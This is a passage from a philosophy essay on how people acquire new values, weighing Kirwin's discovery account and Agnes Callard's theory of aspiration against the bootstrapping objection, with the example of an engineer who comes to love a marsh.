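Even people who look closely end up caring about different things. If people discover values by looking, we might expect careful observers to agree about them, as they do about the weather. Thomas Nagel accepts that some values are objective, but he thinks most of the things people pursue matter only because people are interested in them, and that one would have to be "dotty" to think otherwise.

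Kirwin defends the dotty view by comparing the appreciation of value with ordinary expertise. She imagines several people entering a professor's study. The janitor sees that someone has again put a banana skin in the paper bin. The professor notices that someone has disturbed his papers. His friend, a botanist, is drawn to a rare orchid on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. They notice different things, all of which are really there. In the same way, one person can hear what is good in classical music and another what is good in the blues, perhaps because of what their parents played or how acute their hearing is. Neither has to be wrong, just as a colour-blind person isn't mistaken about colour merely because he can't see some of it.

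This view fits the experience of many people whose tastes have changed. When Kirwin came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always had a strange depth she hadn't been able to see, not that she had switched from disliking big red squares to liking them. She acknowledges that other theories can also explain this experience. She argues only that personal differences in caring don't show that values are unreal, and she doesn't try to prove that they are real. Her argument succeeds, though someone who loved marshes because of a fever might describe his experience in the same words.

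She also imagines someone who doesn't usually enjoy classical music but feels strongly how short and precious life is. A friend who knows this plays him the movement of a late Beethoven quartet that expresses gratitude for being alive. A Humean will point out that the friend's plan relies on something the listener already cares about. But loving life isn't yet loving string quartets, and it would be odd to say that he values the movement only because he values being alive. His love of life may simply help him hear what is in the music.

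This account is harder to apply to parents. Kirwin suggests that they love their children because being a parent gives them a special view of how wonderful those children are. But a father holding his newborn daughter knows hardly anything about her that the midwife doesn't. It seems more likely that his love will lead him to know her so well. Kirwin can reply that every human being is wonderful and that fatherhood only makes the father notice it in his daughter. That may be partly true, but his love probably began with causes that had little to do with seeing her value.

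Expertise doesn't fully explain the difference between the engineer and her colleague either, since they have the same training. But each may have noticed something the other has missed. Kirwin believes that opera is valuable and that learning to appreciate it would dull some of her political convictions. Tolstoy, who found opera repulsive, saw exhausted performers and a dancing master who earned more in a month than ten labourers did in a year. Opera lovers may need to stop noticing such things. The colleague may be thinking about the families on the housing list, and if the engineer thought about them as often as he does, she might not care about the marsh as much.

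When she tries to tell him what is so good about it, she may find that she can't. The survey brief she read in May mentioned both its age and the snipe, and neither moved her then. Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues in *Beyond Words* (2019) that this is common. People often come to value something by experiencing it, and couldn't have fully appreciated its value from a report, however good. She denies that this makes their valuing unreasonable, since a person can have a good reason that they can't fully put into words.

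This weakens one of the main supports for premise 2, the argument that the age of the marsh could matter to the engineer only if she already had some regard for old things. When she says "it's so old", she may mean the particular way this marsh's age shows in its channels, rather than age in general, and she would have to take someone there to show them. That could impress her even if most old things bored her. A person devoted to a rubbish skip could also claim to have a reason they can't put into words, so the claim proves little by itself. It becomes more credible if the person making it can take others to the thing, tell them where to look, and have some of them begin to see what she means.

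### Is a capacity to be moved already a care?

Every version of the discovery account requires that the engineer was already capable of being moved by a marsh. Pinkerton, who watched the film about the textile workers and wanted to join the thugs, could not be moved by the workers' suffering. A defender of proto-cares may say that the engineer's capacity to be moved is the earlier care they were looking for, and that the discovery account is therefore a version of their own.

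But a care has an object, and things can go badly for that object. If the county had drained the marsh the year before the engineer came, she would have lost the chance to love it, but nothing she cared about would have been harmed. Her capacity to love it would have gone unused, which is different from having a wish go unsatisfied. The capacity also doesn't favour one kind of thing the way a care does. The same sensitivity that let her find the marsh charming could let her find the contractor's yard depressing, just as a sense of humour lets a person find some jokes funny and others feeble without making him devoted to any of them.

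Helm's account can preserve this distinction even if caring includes what a person *would* feel in other situations. The engineer would come to dread the pumps, but that doesn't show that she already cared about the marsh in May. If hearing about the pumps then would have upset her, she already cared, at least a little. If it would have upset her only after a summer of looking, she had the capacity to acquire the pattern but not the pattern itself. Her boredom at the draining of the earlier marsh suggests that she was in the second condition.

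In some cases, the person doesn't acquire a new final end. If any film about suffering workers would have upset Roberta, on any day before she saw this one, Sinhababu is probably right that she already wanted people not to suffer. In that case, she learned something new about the world from the film, and a concern she already had gained a new object. Many experiences that feel like discovering a value may be of this kind, and a person can't tell from the feeling whether hers is.

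If a person has only a capacity, it is a condition for caring about something, not an early form of caring. Like good eyesight, the engineer's capacity helps explain why she saw something in the marsh that her colleague didn't, but it wasn't her reason for loving the marsh.

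## Can someone work towards a value she does not yet understand?

The engineer needed a summer to come to appreciate the marsh, but by June she was already staying at the gauges longer than her job required. Callard thinks people often change their own values in this way, by working towards something before they can properly appreciate it. She calls this *aspiration*, and in her book of that name she defends it against an argument that it is impossible.

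### Strawson's dilemma

The argument comes from Galen Strawson, who used it in 1994 to deny that anyone is truly morally responsible. He thought that people could be responsible for what they do only if they had created the values they act on, and that nobody can do this. Callard turns his argument into a dilemma about new values. If a person's new value is continuous with her old ones, it follows from what she valued before, and she hasn't really changed. If it is discontinuous with them, it came to her by accident or through outside influence, so she didn't change herself.

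Suppose a man who values his health learns that swimming would be good for him, and comes to value swimming. He has found a new means to an old end. The change would be greater if he had always hated swimming, but then we can ask why he didn't give up on his health instead. If he cared about his health more than he hated swimming, his old values determined his choice. If nothing determined it, he took up swimming on a whim and was lucky that it did him good.

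Even if he spent years working to live up to his old values, he must have got them from somewhere, and the same dilemma applies to the earlier self who acquired them. The further back we go, the less able that self is to create anything. Callard considers Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between joining the resistance and staying with his mother. She argues that he doesn't make himself a devoted son by choosing to stay. If he already cared deeply for his mother, he was devoted before the choice, and if he didn't, the choice was arbitrary.

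A defender of proto-cares can accept the first half of Strawson's dilemma, and a defender of blindness can accept the second. But the dilemma is about whether a person's change of values is her own doing, whereas the bootstrapping objection is about whether she had a reason for it. So Callard could answer Strawson without answering the bootstrapping objection.

### Self-cultivation, ambition and aspiration

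Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, compares two changes in her own life. As a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the meat they had cooked, and decided that this made her a bad guest. She gave up vegetarianism and even tried to enjoy the meat, because she thought a good guest takes pleasure in what her hosts offer. She calls this kind of change self-cultivation. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain by changing.

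In her early twenties she also began a doctorate in classics. Asked what she hoped to get from it, she thinks she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learnt Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and responsible for keeping the texts alive for other people. This was aspiration, because she was working towards a value she didn't yet have rather than serving one she already had.

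Callard says that she wished for a fulfilling life and could already see something good in the life of a classicist, enough to make her want to learn more. This distinguishes her from Schmidtz's Kate, whose wish for a career led her into surgery but didn't point to surgery in particular.

Callard also distinguishes aspiration from ambition. Wolfson (2024) explains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that an ambitious person, in Callard's sense, takes on a large project for the sake of something she already values. She might study wine to rise socially, for example. She may not know how to get past some obstacle, but she knows why she wants to, whereas an aspirant doesn't fully know why.

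The philosopher Jean Hampton admired an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school, which he had wanted to attend since he was a teenager. Callard points out that he had little to learn about what he wanted. He needed the nerve to disappoint people, but he didn't need help seeing what was good about being a clown.

### The student in the music class

Callard's main example involves two students in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names them Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate anything. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse a shortcut that taught her nothing about music. She doesn't yet love music. She promises herself chocolate for listening to the end of a symphony and imagines herself walking into a concert hall as someone who belongs there.

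It is hard to say why Jane is listening to tonight's symphony. If she says she is listening because music is valuable in itself, she claims to love it more than she does. If she says she is listening for the grade, she sounds like Brad. Giving both answers doesn't help, because together they describe someone who already loves music and has no clear need for a class in how to appreciate it.

According to Callard, Jane has a single reason with two sides. The near side is what appeals to her now, such as the grade, the chocolate and her teacher's approval. The far side is the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds. Callard calls such a reason *proleptic*, meaning anticipatory. Jane listens partly because she knows that she is missing something.

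Jane's position differs from that of someone with a vague end. A man who wants an entertaining evening may not have decided between a party and a film, but he knows that he should finish his work first so that it won't be on his mind. He can therefore explain why he is working. Callard says that an aspirant who buys a bus pass to get to her music class will admit, if pressed, that she doesn't really know why she is buying it, because she doesn't really know why she is taking the class.

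### The later self as the standard

Callard thinks that Strawson's dilemma combines two requirements. First, the old self and the new self must be connected, so that the standards for one depend on the standards for the other. Otherwise the change would be random. Second, the new self must have some value that doesn't depend on the old self's values. These requirements conflict only if the old self has to set the standard for the new one.

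Many philosophers assume that a person's earlier self can give her later self reasons to act. Joseph Raz compares adopting a goal to making a promise. A father who rashly promises his son fireworks may then have a duty to provide them, and a person who embraces a goal similarly gives her later self new reasons. Callard asks what entitles the earlier self to do this. When the value is new, the earlier self's only advantage is that she came first, and the later self understands the value better.

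So Callard reverses the dependence. Jane looks up to the person she hopes to become, rather than designing that person in advance, and judges her present efforts by that person's standards. Her new love of music can then be connected to what she is doing now without following from what she valued before. Causation still runs forwards in time, since Jane's faint appreciation causes her to practise and the practice causes a fuller appreciation. Callard claims only that the fuller appreciation makes the earlier reason a good one.

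Samuel Scheffler and Matt Boyle asked Callard why the later self is needed. If music is already valuable, perhaps its value guides Jane from the start. Callard replies that pinching oneself to stay awake at a concert is normally a sign of not appreciating the music. Jane's pinching counts as a response to the value of music only because she is trying to become someone who can listen without pinching herself.

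This is true of the pinching, but it is a problem for the idea that the later self supplies the standard. Suppose a car kills Jane in the third week of term. The music lover she was trying to become never exists, yet her decision to take the class seems no less reasonable. Callard could say that an imagined self can be a standard even if it never exists, as an architect's drawing is a standard for builders who run out of money. But Jane could have imagined many other future selves, including one who adored the sound of car alarms. Looking up to the music lover makes sense, most naturally, because there is something good in music for her to hear. If so, the value of music does more to set the standard than Callard allows.

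Premise 1 of the bootstrapping objection also requires that something make music worth caring about from *Jane's* point of view. A reason that only her later self could appreciate wouldn't be enough. Callard says that Jane already partly grasps music's value, so Callard's reply depends largely on what this partial grasp is.

### Choosing to become someone else

L. A. Paul raises a related problem. She argues that some experiences teach a person things she couldn't have learnt in any other way, and also change what she wants. Having a first child may be such an experience. A woman deciding whether to have a child wants to know how good it would be for her, but she can't know what it is like until she has one, and by then she may judge it by different preferences.

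In his review *Aspiration*, Hartman describes decision theory as taking a person's preferences and the likelihood of satisfying them, and picking the option that promises to satisfy them best. Suppose a student now gives a psychology course a value of 7 and a music course a value of 3. If she took the music course, she would come to love music and would then give the course a value of 9. She should study psychology by her present preferences, but music by the preferences she would have afterwards. Paul's problem is worse, because the student can't work out the 9 beforehand. She would already have to appreciate music to know what appreciating it would be worth to her.

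The Philosophers' Magazine's review, *Aspiration*, explains where Callard departs from Paul and from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions. They treat reasoning as leading up to a decision to be changed, after which the change runs its course. Callard thinks that people change themselves and keep reasoning as they do so. *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason 2019) recounts that Callard denies that people who decide to have children are stepping off a cliff. They have often imagined being parents, read about it and watched other people's children, partly with a view to having their own. Their decision to go ahead comes in the middle of a longer change.

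Hartman reports that Callard also argues from the grief of people who learn they can't have children. Paul's approach seems to make this grief irrational, since these people don't know what they are missing. The grief makes more sense if they have spent years learning to see the world as parents do and have partly succeeded, because then they have begun to love something they will never have.

Wolfson is right, though, that parenthood and music classes are very different. Babysitting is not much like being a parent, because a babysitter goes home at the end of the evening. Many parents say that they changed the moment they met their child, which doesn't sound like a rational process of learning. A student who dislikes her music class can drop it after a few weeks, and if she continues, she will probably like music in the same way as before, only more. Callard's gradual process is therefore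 a good answer to Paul where people can take small steps and turn back, but a weaker one where nothing they do beforehand is much like the experience itself.

### Would ordinary reasons be enough?

Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors, having time to clear his mind and meeting a challenge. He set out to enjoy running for its own sake, and he succeeded. Running became easier, and he began to enjoy things about it that he hadn't noticed before, such as keeping to his course despite various pains. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, though the reasons changed.

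Callard argues that a desire can explain why someone tries to satisfy it, but not why she tries to deepen it. Katsafanas accepts this for a single desire and replies that people nearly always act on several. He also sees nothing mysterious in a reason with two sides. A good tennis player wants an opponent who might beat him but also wants to win, and only the two wants together explain whom he chooses to play.

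But the tennis player feels both wants now, while Jane can't yet feel most of what is good about music. Katsafanas's own story is closer to Jane's, but Callard could call it self-cultivation, because he tried to enjoy running for the sake of things he already valued. Callard also objects in general to explaining a long change by giving each step a separate reason. If Jane listened to one symphony for chocolate and another for a grade, and woke up one day loving music, she wouldn't have been aiming at that love.

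Katsafanas's story doesn't help a defender of the bootstrapping objection either. His liking for fresh air explains why he kept running, but by the end he loved running itself. He explains this partly by the new things he noticed to enjoy, which he treats as reasons from the moment he noticed them. According to premise 2, they could be reasons for him only through something he already cared about. So even if Katsafanas can do without proleptic reasons, his account still seems to work only if premise 2 is false.

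Curiosity and trust are other ordinary reasons that might explain Jane's pursuit of music. Wolfson wants to try liver and onions. He has never eaten liver, so he doesn't know what it will be like, and he can learn to appreciate the dish only by eating it. But he has always liked trying new food, which explains why he orders it without any new theory of reasons. Jane may be curious about music in the same way. Or she may have noticed that people she respects get more out of it than she does, and want to find out why. Katsafanas adds that people rarely understand their own aims completely. Someone arguing with a friend about who is to blame may be moved by jealousy she hasn't noticed, but she still knows that she is arguing.

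These explanations seem right about why Jane joins the class, but they don't explain why she still loves music once she is no longer curious or concerned about what her friends think. If curiosity had been her reason for loving music, she should have stopped loving it once her curiosity was satisfied.

### Does the aspirant want anything?

Wolfson's main complaint is that Callard's aspirants don't seem to want what they pursue. A student who likes music a little and wants to hear more in it is easy to understand. Wolfson recalls being baffled, put off and intrigued all at once when he first heard free improvisation. Someone who reacts that way can say why she is taking a class. But Callard's student bribes herself with chocolate and reproaches herself for being bored. Wolfson suspects that guilt about her own shortcomings motivates her, and that she would have pursued stamp collecting or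 snail racing in the same way if she had believed she ought to appreciate it.

Wolfson makes the same complaint about Alcibiades, the gifted young politician in Plato's *Symposium*, whom Callard treats as a failed aspirant. Wolfson sees plenty of shame in Alcibiades but no interest in philosophy. Talking with Socrates makes Alcibiades ashamed of his way of life, but he goes back to it as soon as he leaves. He offers to sleep with Socrates in return for wisdom. Socrates declines and suggests that they think things through together in future. Alcibiades doesn't take him up on this, and he is still complaining about the rejection when he tells the story.

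Callard could reply that people who love what they do also have to force themselves at times, as the engineer did when she dragged herself out of bed after nine days of rain. Callard also doesn't deny that aspirants feel something. She describes a person who happens to live in Osaka, eats extraordinarily well there and develops a spark of interest in food. That spark is a real liking, even though it isn't enough to explain the years of work that turn it into a passion.

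Callard is harder to defend when she says that aspirants pay more attention to themselves than they should. On her account, a student who wants to love music has to divide her attention between the orchestra and the question of whether she is concentrating. This does happen, but Callard also counts making a friend as aspiration, and someone who spends an evening monitoring her progress as a friend is probably making little progress. In June the engineer was watching which channels filled first, not asking herself whether she had become the kind of person who likes marshes. Murdoch's student of Russian also learns by attending to the verbs.

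Wolfson thinks Callard is wrong to replace a partial grasp with a proleptic one. Jane has a partial grasp now, but she will have the far side of a proleptic reason only later, if all goes well. So, he says, she has one reason, such as the grade, and lacks the other, and joining them doesn't produce anything in between.

Wolfson discusses two women in Callard's book, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with this, but Anne wants to enjoy it more. Callard thinks that only Anne has a reason to take a music class, and that followers of Williams can't explain why. *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning to value something new can't consist in satisfying the values one already has. Wolfson replies that Anne, unlike Sue, is dissatisfied, and that dissatisfaction is an ordinary part of a person's motivational set.

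He is right about that, but it matters what Anne is dissatisfied with. If she only wanted more enjoyment, a drug that made music more pleasant would satisfy her. She thinks there is more in the music than she can hear, and when a quartet bores her, she suspects the fault is hers. Her dissatisfaction includes a belief that the music has some value she can't yet appreciate. That belief is probably what Callard's talk of a far side amounts to, and Anne has it now.

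### Trying, pretending and being wrong

Anne's belief could be false. Thomason imagines trying to like yoga and telling herself that she feels relaxed when she is confused and uncomfortable. Callard distinguishes trying to like something from pretending to like it, but Thomason points out that a beginner may not know which she is doing, and her friends may not know either, especially if people feel they ought to like yoga.

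Callard also holds that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because being a gangster has no value to learn about. A would-be gangster can only be ambitious for money or power. Thomason worries that this view leaves out values that aren't respectable. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and Thomason can imagine the band working hard at it, playing faster and turning up the amplifiers. It would take some effort to say what was good about this, but it isn't obvious that there was nothing good about it.

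Someone who is trying to see the worth of a rubbish skip may feel the same as Anne does. She has a faint sense that the skip is special and blames herself when it looks ordinary. Over time, Anne should begin to hear the second violin answering the first, while the other woman goes on hoping without making progress. Callard accepts that at some stage it becomes fair to tell an aspirant to give up, and it would be fair to tell the other woman so at that point.

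### Is a partial grasp a proto-care?

If Anne already likes music a little for its own sake, a defender of proto-cares may say that Callard has come to accept his view. On his view, Anne's partial grasp is an unformed care that has become a formed one by the end of the course.

A proto-care is supposed to be present from the start, whereas the engineer's partial grasp of the marsh dates from about June. But the defender could reply that he had put the date too early, and that the engineer cared about the marsh a little by June and the same care had grown by September. She would then be on the first side of Strawson's dilemma, where nothing really changes.

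Callard would answer that growing isn't the same as working out what one already has. Jane's liking for the tune in a slow movement doesn't imply that she will like fugues, and she could think about the tune for a year without coming to enjoy one. She has to listen to some. She may also come to disagree with her earlier self, perhaps finding that the tune that first attracted her is the least interesting thing in the piece. A person who makes an old end more specific still wants what she wanted before, so she can check her choice against it. In that case, Jane can't check her later taste against her first impression, because she now thinks it was mostly wrong.

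This seems a good reason to deny that a partial grasp contains the later care, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to have a partial grasp.

### The first step

Callard says that aspiration begins before the aspirant controls it. In a passage that Hartman and Wolfson both quote, she argues that people would have no reason to seek out something they did not appreciate at all. Parents and teachers show children what is worth caring about before the children can choose. In an adult, the process may start with a performance, a church service or a new group of friends.

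Hartman objects that this conflicts with Callard's claim that people are responsible for the parts of themselves that aspiration helps to explain. If aspiration starts before Jane is doing anything, she would be responsible for something that merely happened to her. Callard could answer that Jane's responsibility starts when she begins to act. A friend may have dragged her to her first concert, but she chose to go to the later ones.

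That is also a reasonable reply to Strawson. He assumed that if the new value didn't come from the person's old values, it came entirely from outside. Callard can accept that the first inkling came from outside and still say that most of what followed was the person's own work.

The bootstrapping objection is harder to answer, because a reply has to show that the inkling itself was a response to something. Other people can supply part of an answer for Jane. If her grandmother has good judgement and loves Schubert, Jane has some reason to think that Schubert is worth the trouble. But the engineer had no teacher and no grandmother who loved marshes. Callard says that aspirants rely on people who already have the value, as a child learning to ride a bicycle relies on whoever is holding the saddle. Wolfson mentions an exception, the blues guitarist Paul Pena, who heard Tuvan music and taught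 himself throat singing and Tuvan. Pena presumably had recordings, but he started because he heard the music.

Suppose the fog lifted on the first clear morning in June while the engineer was reading a gauge, and she saw every channel in the marsh shining at once. If her delight was a way of becoming aware of how lovely the marsh was, as Mitchell suggests such feelings can be, then her first inkling was a response to the marsh. If it was only an effect of sunlight on someone who had been cold for a week, it wasn't a response to anything, and a defender of blindness is right about it. Callard's theory doesn't settle which is true, because it begins once the engineer has an inkling. A defender of either the discovery account or blindness could therefore accept nearly all of it.

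It is also uncertain whether the engineer was an aspirant, since she never set out to love marshes. Thomason describes someone who starts getting up early because it is the only time she can exercise, notices that she has more energy in the mornings, and eventually finds she has become a morning person. This woman changed without aspiring to. Requiring conscious effort for aspiration would rule out many gradual changes, but without that requirement it is hard to exclude the morning person. Callard allows that people may find they have been aspiring for some time without having decided to. The engineer probably counts as an aspirant from the evening she first stayed late because she wanted to see more, although she might have given the gauges as her excuse.

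### Does it help to go slowly?

A critic may say that Callard has only divided the problem into smaller steps. Suppose we could measure how much the engineer cares about the marsh, and the figure is 0 in May, 1 in early June, 2 a week later and 10 in September. Her care at level 1 may give her a reason to do what someone at that level would do, but it doesn't seem to give her a reason to care more. If nothing else does either, then part of the increase from 1 to 2 has no reason behind it. The same is true of every later week's increase, so by September nearly all of her care is unexplained. Making the steps smaller doesn't help, because her care at each step still doesn't give her a reason to care more.

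This argument is sound if the engineer has nothing to draw on each week except the care she had the week before. Callard's best reply is that she does have something else to draw on. Suppose a birdwatcher has a hunch that snipe are nesting near the sluice. The hunch is too weak to justify believing it, but it is a good enough reason to walk over and look. If she finds a nest, she has an excellent reason to believe it, which the hunch did not give her. Similarly, the engineer's inkling in June only has to give her a reason to stay another hour. During that hour she sees how the water flows round a fallen willow, and if this can be a reason to care about the marsh, she now has more reason to care than she had when the hour began.

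So time matters because it lets the engineer find things out. Someone who rushed through the marsh in an afternoon would miss most of what the engineer saw, and so would someone who spent all summer there without looking. Gradual learning also explains why the change was partly the engineer's own doing, since she chose to stay and look. But the reply works only if what she saw could give her a reason to care that did not come from what she already cared about. A strict defender of premise 2 will deny that it could, however long she looked.
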